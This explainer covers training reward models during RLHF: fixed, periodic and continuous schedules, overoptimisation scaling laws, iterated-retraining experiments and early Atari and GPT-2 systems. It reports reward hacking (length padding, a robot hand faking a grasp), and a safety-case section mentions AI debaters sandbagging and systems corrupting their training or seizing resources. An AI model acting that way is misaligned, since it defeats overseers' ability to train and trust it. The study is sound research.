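# Practical barriers to training reward models during language-model reinforcement learning

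## Fixed, periodically retrained and continuously trained reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from those records to give any answer a score that predicts human preference. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and an answer sampled from it for training a rollout.

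Laboratories usually hold the reward model fixed during reinforcement learning. The policy keeps changing, and after enough updates it gives answers unlike any that people compared, so the reward model has to score them by extrapolation. This growing difference is called distribution shift. It can lead to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. One remedy is to gather preferences on the newer answers and update the reward model with them, either between reinforcement-learning runs or during a run. Both approaches are commonly called "online RLHF", but whether the updates justify the extra labels, computation and engineering, and any loss of stability, depends a good deal on which approach is used.

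Reward models matter most where no rule can decide whether an answer is good. For mathematics and code, laboratories now often use verifiable rewards, which are computed by a rule or test, such as matching an answer or running unit tests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ran reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards first and added preference reward models in a final, mixed stage.

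### From labels to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes the standard pipeline. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A preference label records which of two or more answers a person or an AI judge preferred, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise labels. The researchers trained the reward model on these labels. In the final step, the policy, which started as the fine-tuned model, answered another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far one update can move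 the policy) adjusted the policy toward higher scores.

A reward model is itself usually a language model with one part exchanged. As Lambert explains, developers attach a reward head, a small final layer that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. To connect that number to human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

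$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, a lead of three points about 95%. Training then minimises the loss

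$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference labels, $y_w$ the answer the judge chose, $y_l$ the one the judge rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the set. The loss is small when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a wide margin. Its gradient is largest on the pairs that the model gets most wrong.

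This loss depends only on differences between scores. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI's researchers had to set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss does not make a refitted reward model keep the old model's zero point.

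The formula is also an idealisation. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) object that it forces preferences to be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), which human choices sometimes are not. They also cite the roughly 70% accuracy of reward models in practice as a sign that the formula falls short. That evidence is weaker, because much of the shortfall may be disagreement among people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of unseen labelers with 69.6% accuracy. Either way, fresh labels can make a reward model about as good on the policy's new answers as it was on the old ones, but they cannot be expected to make it exact.

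### The objective and its baselines

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning solves the following problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \rho,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the collection of prompts, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of the ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The second term is the KL penalty, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy nearer to the reference. The maximisation is over $\theta$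 only, and the reward model is "fixed" in the sense that $\phi$ stays constant.

The penalty partly substitutes for updating the reward model, because it keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that the reward model learned from. Developers often set it low. Anthropic's researchers used a coefficient of 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and thought the term "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Lambert observes that many developers who adapted RLHF code to reasoning tasks have switched the penalty off. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, describes a variant that resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round. This limits how far the policy can move in one round, but not in total.

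Some prompts are easier than others, so a raw score is a poor measure of how good an answer was for its prompt. Reinforcement-learning algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual score on that prompt, and raise the probability of answers that score above it. A baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

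PPO trains a value network alongside the policy to predict, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how much reward is still to come. It uses this prediction as its baseline and scores the answer by how far the actual reward is above or below it. The drawback is that PPO needs this second network, which is typically about as large as the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage $(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$, its distance from the group's average score in standard deviations. *OR Else* (2026) notes that how informative this advantage is depends on the size of the group and how much its scores differ.

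Once the reward model starts to change, a group average still always uses the current scores, whereas a value network relies on estimates it learned from earlier ones.

### Three schedules

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) defines the alternatives most clearly, because it builds all of them from the same parts and compares them. Labels arrive in batches of 64 prompts, with one comparison of two answers per prompt. There are $T$ batches, and $\phi_0$ and $\theta_0$ are the initial parameters of the reward model and the policy.

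| | Fixed reward model | Periodic retraining | Continuous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in Asghari and colleagues | offline RLHF | periodic RLHF | online RLHF |
| Who generates the labelled answers | the initial policy, for all $T$ batches | the policy from the previous round, for each block of $\tau$ batches | the current policy, for every batch |
| When the reward model is refitted | never: one fit, before policy training | after each block, on all labels so far | after every batch, by a small adjustment |
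| Reward model starts from | $\phi_0$ | $\phi_0$, again in each round | its own latest parameters |
| Policy starts from | $\theta_0$ | $\theta_0$, again in each round | its own latest parameters |

In their experiments $\tau$ was 400 batches, so a round of periodic retraining used 25,600 new labels before anything changed. Continuous training updates both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts. The policy samples sixteen answers to each prompt, a simulator standing in for human raters compares two of them, and one gradient step on the 64 comparisons takes the reward model from $\phi_t$ to $\phi_{t+1}$. The policy then updates against $\phi_{t+1}$. In all three schedules the KL term pulls the policy toward a running average of its own past parameters instead of a frozen reference.

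Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, restart the reward model from the same base in every round, with a new random head. They vary the training set, which can hold only the latest labels, all labels so far, or a sample of constant size, and the policy's starting point, which can be the fine-tuned model, the last round's policy, or a blend. *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative variant instead keeps training the old reward model on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of historical data. *DeepSeekMath* calls this "continuous training" in its algorithm listing, but by the definitions in the table it is periodic retraining with a warm start, since the reward model changes only between rounds of policy training.

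Continuous training requires both a short interval between updates and parameters that carry over from one update to the next. If $\tau$ were one batch and each period restarted from $\phi_0$ and $\theta_0$, a developer would train two networks afresh after every 64 labels. Asghari and colleagues say this approach becomes computationally onerous as $\tau$ shrinks.

The order of updates within a cycle matters less to the definition, so both of the following methods count as continuous training. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), each step samples answers, scores them, updates the policy and then updates the reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead updates the reward model on fresh samples before using it to supply any reward. The policy in that paper is a judge that writes critiques, and the reward model scores those critiques.

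### What continuous training is not

Practitioners often describe PPO and GRPO as online reinforcement learning because the policy learns from answers it has just produced rather than from stored ones. The term describes the policy's training data, not whether the reward model is updated. In the offline RLHF of Asghari and colleagues, for example, the policy samples new answers at every update, but a frozen reward model scores them. A reward model can also keep training without learning anything about the policy's current answers. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) includes such a model as a comparison, which continues to train but only on static preference data.

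Some methods have no separate reward model to update. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes DPO as refining the policy directly through a loss built on the Bradley-Terry model. DPO can use a fixed set of labels or labels that people keep collecting as the policy changes, and Wolf and colleagues list offline, online and hybrid versions. The online version has the same expense of fresh labels as continuous reward-model training, but without a reward model it avoids the question of how a changing reward affects the policy. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a reward model and could not make it competitive with their own online method, though this is one team's experience with its own algorithms.

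The value network is the easiest component to mistake for a continuously trained reward model, because it trains throughout a PPO run and OpenAI's researchers initialised InstructGPT's value network from the reward model. But a value network learns from the rewards that the policy has received, whereas a reward model learns from preference labels, which people can use to correct its errors. The value network's predictions therefore adjust as the policy changes but reproduce the fixed reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates long answers, a well-trained value network predicts high reward for long answers.

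### Two hard cases

An AI judge is a language model that reads an answer together with a list of written criteria and returns a score. If the policy trains directly on that score, and the developers rewrite the criteria halfway through the run without changing the judge's weights, the judge is a fixed reward model with changing criteria. Nobody has to fit a reward model again, but the same answer can now receive a different score, as it could after a gradient step on $\phi$, so stability is still a concern. If the judge instead supplies preference labels to a separate reward model, the classification depends on that model's training schedule.

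The other case is a laboratory that refits its reward model every week on comparisons of its newest policy's answers, then starts a new reinforcement-learning run against the result. This is periodic retraining, even though the updates are frequent, because $\phi$ stays fixed within each run. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls a procedure of this kind "iterated online RLHF" and notes that this use of "online" is unconventional, because a new model is trained in each iteration. The usage persisted, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, gives "Iterated-RLHF or Online-RLHF" as two names for one process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines online RLHF as a loop that adds a single comparison, refits the reward model to the whole dataset and optimises the policy again. This definition is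 convenient for proofs but resembles neither a weekly refit nor a single gradient step.

The interval between changes to the reward model is best measured in policy updates. A policy trained for thousands of steps against the same reward model has many chances to find and exploit the reward model's errors, whether the run lasts an afternoon or a week.

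## How a fixed reward model fails, and how much retraining helps

Suppose human labelers compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one because it contained more information. The reward model learns, among other things, to score longer answers higher. When reinforcement learning begins, the policy's answers vary in length by chance. The longer ones score higher, so each update makes long answers slightly more likely, and for a while the answers improve. Eventually the average answer passes 300 words and the added length is padding. The labels don't cover answers this long, so the reward model extrapolates and scores them higher still, and the next update makes the policy's answers even longer. Nothing inside the training loop can reverse this, because the score is the only information about quality that the policy receives.

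Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to illustrate this failure, and mention that policies in their other experiments did produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They distinguish it from a milder problem, which is noise. Suppose the score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent random error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with score $s$, the average true quality is

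$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the error in the score varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this kind of noise shrinks the gains from training but never turns them into losses. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the relationship between the two changes as training changes the policy. Gao and colleagues suspect that most of the fall comes from the reward model failing outside its training distribution. Retraining on fresh labels can correct that failure but does not remove the noise.

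### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model defines quality in this experiment, any gap between the two scores is the proxy's error.

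They optimised with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt and the one the proxy scores highest is selected, so the policy's parameters don't change. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the selected answer with $n=10$ was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. With $n=100$ it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. With $n=30{,}000$ it was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and the pattern becomes clear only after averaging over many prompts.

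Gao and colleagues express that pattern in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. (With natural logarithms the unit of KL divergence is the nat.) If $R$ is the average gold score, set to zero for the initial policy, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

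The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its derivative is zero, so $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$. This gives $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and a peak height of $\beta d^*$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, values chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, the gold score peaks at 0.74 when $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$, or about 55 nats. At twice that $d$, or about 218 nats, the gold score has fallen to 0.45. At $d = e^3 \approx 20$, or about 403 nats, it is no better than before training, even though the proxy's score has risen throughout.

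For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The divergence equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it doesn't need to be measured. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, again purely for illustration, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when $d^* = 2$. This is a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 lowers the gold score to 0.6.

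Gao and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same improvement. The gap between 4 and 55 nats reflects this, although the exact figures are invented. Reinforcement learning uses more because each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and some of the movement is unrelated to the reward. The same divergence may therefore be dangerous for best-of-$n$ but harmless for reinforcement learning.

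A policy can be optimized further against a larger reward model before the gold score starts to fall. In the reinforcement-learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, small reductions move the peak a lot. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.09 in the example above moves the peak from 55 nats to about 106. More labels also helped, though the researchers found no equally simple rule for their effect. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it. Policy size made surprisingly little difference, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

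The KL penalty is the usual substitute for updating the reward model, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, which a developer could also achieve by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, says a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation but requires more training steps.

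The exact formula for best-of-$n$ is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning. It was chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at the starting point, which the paper that proposed it concedes is probably wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4. But a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted those data about as well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the logarithmic formula. Removing the separate reward model does not appear to prevent overoptimisation.

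Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict what periodic retraining should achieve. Divide a journey of length $d$ into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, with a new reward model for each round. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and the distances simply add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

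so retraining adds $\beta d \log k$. In the example, four rounds would lift the score at $d = 7.4$ from 0.74 to about 1.76. The formula has a stranger consequence as well. The peak moves to four times the distance and becomes four times as high, and with forty rounds it would be forty times as high. Gao and colleagues did not believe this could continue indefinitely. They expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, and left the experiment to others.

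### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues ran that experiment with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million, and proxies that mostly had 70 million. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new proxy, and the policy took 6,000 PPO steps against it. They ran four rounds, repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and tested the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

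With a single round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those distances however the researchers combined the preference data, provided the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model in each round.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Keeping only the newest 1,000 labels, or a mixed sample of constant size, worked less well, and it made little difference whether the sample covered every prompt. This doesn't show that reward models need labels from both old and new policies, because by the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others. Wolf and colleagues themselves connect its success to the earlier finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. They did not include a run with 4,000 labels on the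 initial policy's answers, so the pooled result cannot separate the benefit of fresh labels from the benefit of extra ones. Fresh labels do help even without a larger dataset, since the runs that used only the newest labels had exactly as many as the first round and still avoided the collapse.

To carry information forward without retraining on an ever larger dataset, the researchers also tried combining the reward models from every round. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging either the scores or the parameters gave results much like those of the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they approached the results from pooled data. The smaller proxies may have been too weak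 for combining them to help much.

The largest failure came from starting each round with the previous round's policy. These policies overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their answers had also become less varied, so reinforcement learning had little variation to work with. Starting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable method, although it discards everything the policy has learned. Blending the last policy's parameters with those it had started the round from gave steady improvement but could not fix the seeds that had gone most wrong.

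This result does not transfer directly to continuous training, even though continuous training carries the policy's parameters over from one update to the next. The policies that failed took 6,000 steps between corrections, long enough for their performance to peak and then decline, while a policy under continuous training gets a corrected reward model every few steps. The same difference weakens the experiment as evidence against Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes short rounds. Wolf and colleagues showed that a correction can come too late, but they did not test whether frequent, small corrections would have kept the same policies from failing.

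The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed in each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. Part of it was not visible in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, they found that the two drifted apart again at high divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first.

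No theorem guarantees that repeated retraining eventually settles, either. A reward model is stable if a developer can optimise a policy against it, collect labels on that policy's answers, refit, and get the same reward model back. A known proof shows that retraining converges to a stable model, but it requires, among other conditions, that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this condition.

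All of these results come from small models and simulated judges. Real labelers get tired and change their minds, which the gold model doesn't simulate. Still, retraining clearly prevented the worst outcomes in these experiments, and the first two or three rounds provided most of the benefit.

### Why some safety arguments need training to continue

Some proposals for making AI systems safe assume that when a system starts to behave badly in a new situation, further training will correct it before the damage accumulates.

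In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions and only its average behaviour matters. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference in expected utility that any one decision can make, provided the system behaves well afterwards. Let $k$ be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The goal is for the system's total utility over $T$ decisions to fall short of a well-aligned system's by at most $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$. The average shortfall per decision is then at most $O(\rho k/\sqrt{T})$. Ignoring the constant factor, this limit is 1% of $\rho k$ after 10,000 decisions and 0.1% after a million.

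If this bound holds, distribution shift is no longer a separate problem. When the inputs change, the system performs poorly until the developer trains it on the new ones, so nobody has to anticipate the difficult cases.

Christiano's bound depends on four assumptions. The first is a perfect objective, meaning that the developer can compute the utility of each decision exactly. He accepts that nobody can do this in practice and that a weaker version would have to do. The second is that the system cannot corrupt its own training or seize resources before retraining catches up. The third is that it sometimes acts at random, so that the utilities of different actions are well defined. The fourth is that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, keeps up with changing data about as well as it provably does on convex problems, where any local minimum is also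 the global one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano offers reasons to expect a similar bound there but no proof.

Christiano's argument concerns retraining the AI system, which corresponds to the policy, and takes the objective as given. If the objective is a fixed reward model with errors, further training moves the policy along the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, and each additional step past the peak lowers the true reward. Whether continued training helps or harms therefore depends on whether the reward is right. Updating the reward model is one way to keep it approximately right on new inputs, which supports the hardest premise of Christiano's argument but does not guarantee it.

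Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build the same idea into a more concrete plan. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge decides who won, and reinforcement learning rewards them accordingly. The hypothetical system is an agent that does AI research inside a company, in a sealed datacentre that the company resets after each fixed run of, for example, 12 hours. A developer would have to defend four claims:

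1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither could do better by changing its policy.
2. In that state the system is wrong in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Online training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past a somewhat larger $\varepsilon$.
4. The company can tolerate an error rate of $\varepsilon$ without an unacceptable outcome.

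The third claim requires training to continue throughout deployment. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developer retrains the models every $k$ steps. Buhl and colleagues specify that this retraining uses the same reward function as before deployment. The developer must also show that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model.

Here too, the policy changes while the reward stays fixed, so trusting the reward depends on other assumptions. Human judgements must reliably favour correct answers on the questions that reach a judge. Because a trained model simulates the human judge in the sketch, its systematic errors must also stay small. The debate format must prevent a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in practice. The developer also needs evidence that the debaters are not avoiding high-reward strategies to keep training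 from reinforcing those strategies. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to obtain such evidence robustly, and they do not think a strong safety case of this kind is possible yet.

The simulated judge is the part most vulnerable to distribution shift. Like a reward model, it is a learned model that supplies rewards, and the debaters will keep finding arguments unlike those it learned from. Periodically retraining it on new human judgements would be an obvious precaution, but this would correct only the errors that people can see. Gao and colleagues note a related limit of their own experiment, which leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what they really want. As an example of such a mismatch, they cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If asked for more labels, the same viewers would have approved of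 the same trick. Christiano has a similar worry that in low-stakes settings, things could deteriorate through many small steps, none of which people understand.

### When a fixed reward model may be enough

Developers can stop training before overoptimisation makes the policy's answers worse. Lambert calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model, and that may be true of a policy that optimises without limit. But in the worked example, stopping training before 55 nats avoids the decline. Developers can find roughly where to stop by having people rate a sample of answers from time to time, without training another reward model. DeepSeek-R1's developers did something like this when they kept their preference-reward stage short after seeing the policy exploit the reward model.

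Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give this position some theory. They ask how much true reward a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if it may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain over the initial policy is then at most

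$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms inside the minimum are separate constraints. Moving only $K$ nats limits how selective the policy can be, however good its information. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ distinct answers, so in this model the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among them.

If $K$ is the smaller term, the limit does not depend on $M$, so more labels cannot raise it. Suppose $M = 30{,}000$ and every answer is relevant to every prompt, so that $p = 1$. The second term is then about 11 nats, and under this bound more labels would not help a policy that stays well within 11 nats. Beyond that point, ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 10%.

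Simple tasks may be more forgiving because of $p$, which Aouad and colleagues treat as a rough measure of how well labels on one prompt carry over to others. In a narrow task, such as writing in a cheerful tone, the same labels are relevant to almost every prompt, so $p$ is high. For a general assistant, $p$ might be 0.01, and the same 30,000 comparisons would support only about 6.4 nats. These numbers are illustrative, and the link to simplicity is an inference from the model. OpenAI's 2019 comparison of labels collected online and offline was an early direct test of whether fresh labels are necessary.

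Experiments support the broad shape of this relationship. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this test hardly distinguishes the two. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, which indicates that returns to labels of this kind diminish steeply.

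The theory applies only when the developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Retraining on the policy's latest answers breaks that rule by design, because a policy that has already learned from earlier labels determines which answers get compared next. Aouad and colleagues list such adaptive collection as future work. They also never trained a policy, and only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.

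Their 11-nat figure should not be treated as a limit for reinforcement learning either. Wolf and colleagues' policies did well at 50 nats and above with only a few thousand labeled pairs, as one would expect if much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that do not affect the reward.

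## The early systems that trained the reward model during learning

Researchers were training reward models continuously before they tried the method on large language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots without giving them the game score or any other programmed reward. Three processes ran in parallel. The first ran the agent and updated it to increase the reward model's score. The second sent pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour to a person, who picked the better clip. The third kept fitting the reward model to these choices and passed its latest parameters to the agent.

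The researchers adjusted their training method because the reward kept changing. They chose policy-gradient algorithms, which include PPO, because they expected these to handle a changing reward. They rescaled the reward model's output to a constant mean and spread. They also collected labels fastest at the beginning. An Atari run started with 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's play. The labelling rate then fell to about half its initial level by 5 million frames and a tenth by 45 million. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that thousands of old labels would not outweigh the new ones.

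Contractors took three to five seconds to label each comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing time of one Atari run.

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with labels collected only at the start, to test whether labels were needed throughout training. They simulated these labels from the true reward, using 700 for each robotics task and about 5,000 for each Atari game. The agents did badly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

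This test put fixed reward models at a disadvantage because they were trained on labels of an agent's random behaviour. A pretrained language model can already write readable text, so labels on its first answers are much closer to what the reward model will have to score later. The agents also had no KL penalty to keep them near familiar behaviour. A commenter on nostalgebraist's *on learning to summarize* (2020), a forum post about OpenAI's later work, suggested that the missing penalty was enough to explain the failure, but nobody in the discussion tested this guess.

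A follow-up experiment tested fixed reward models under much more favorable conditions. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models that had already trained alongside successful agents, on 6,800 labels per run, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In none of the nine games did the new agents do significantly better than agents whose reward model had kept learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, with game scores collapsing as the predicted reward rose.

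The training data for these reward models included skilled play, so a lack of good examples cannot explain the result. A new agent makes different mistakes as it learns, and the reward models gave some of those mistakes high scores. When labelling continued, annotators could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary drops in performance, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent exploitation only when the feedback had stopped. It is uncertain how far this applies to language, because an agent in a game can collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly, which is harder to do in a short answer.

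### OpenAI's 2019 system

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. They gave it four tasks, two of which were to continue a passage of fiction, either in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

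Labelers hired through the company Scale AI read four answers to each prompt and picked the best. The reward model gave answer $b$ the following probability of being the one they picked:

$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

With two answers instead of four, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The summarisation runs used up to 60,000 labels for about 50,000 distinct questions, because 5% of the questions went to five labelers each to measure agreement.

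Each run lasted 2 million episodes, where an episode is one prompt and one answer. The researchers trained the reward model once before the first episode and refitted it 19 times during the run. For each refit, they discarded the old reward model, attached a new randomly initialized head to a copy of the starting language model, and trained it for one pass on all the labels collected so far. They then rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's answers, so that successive reward models had the same zero point and scale. They did not reset the policy when they refitted the reward model. The system was therefore a hybrid of continuous training, because the reward changed during the run, and periodic retraining, because each new reward model started afresh.

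A formula set how many labels the researchers needed before episode $n$ could begin:

$$l(n) = N_r^0 + (N_r - N_r^0)\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\Big)^2\right)$$

Here $N_r^0$ is the number of labels collected before the run, $N_r$ is the final number of labels, and $N_\pi$ is the number of episodes, 2 million. Halfway through the run, $n/N_\pi = 1/2$ and the last bracket equals $1 - 1/4$, so 75% of the labels beyond the initial set should have been collected. A quarter of the way through, the share is 44%.

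Ziegler and colleagues do not give the size of the initial set of labels. If it was 10,000 out of 60,000, then 47,500 labels would be due by the halfway point. The system would need one new label for every 20 episodes at the start, one for every 40 at halfway, and almost none at the end.

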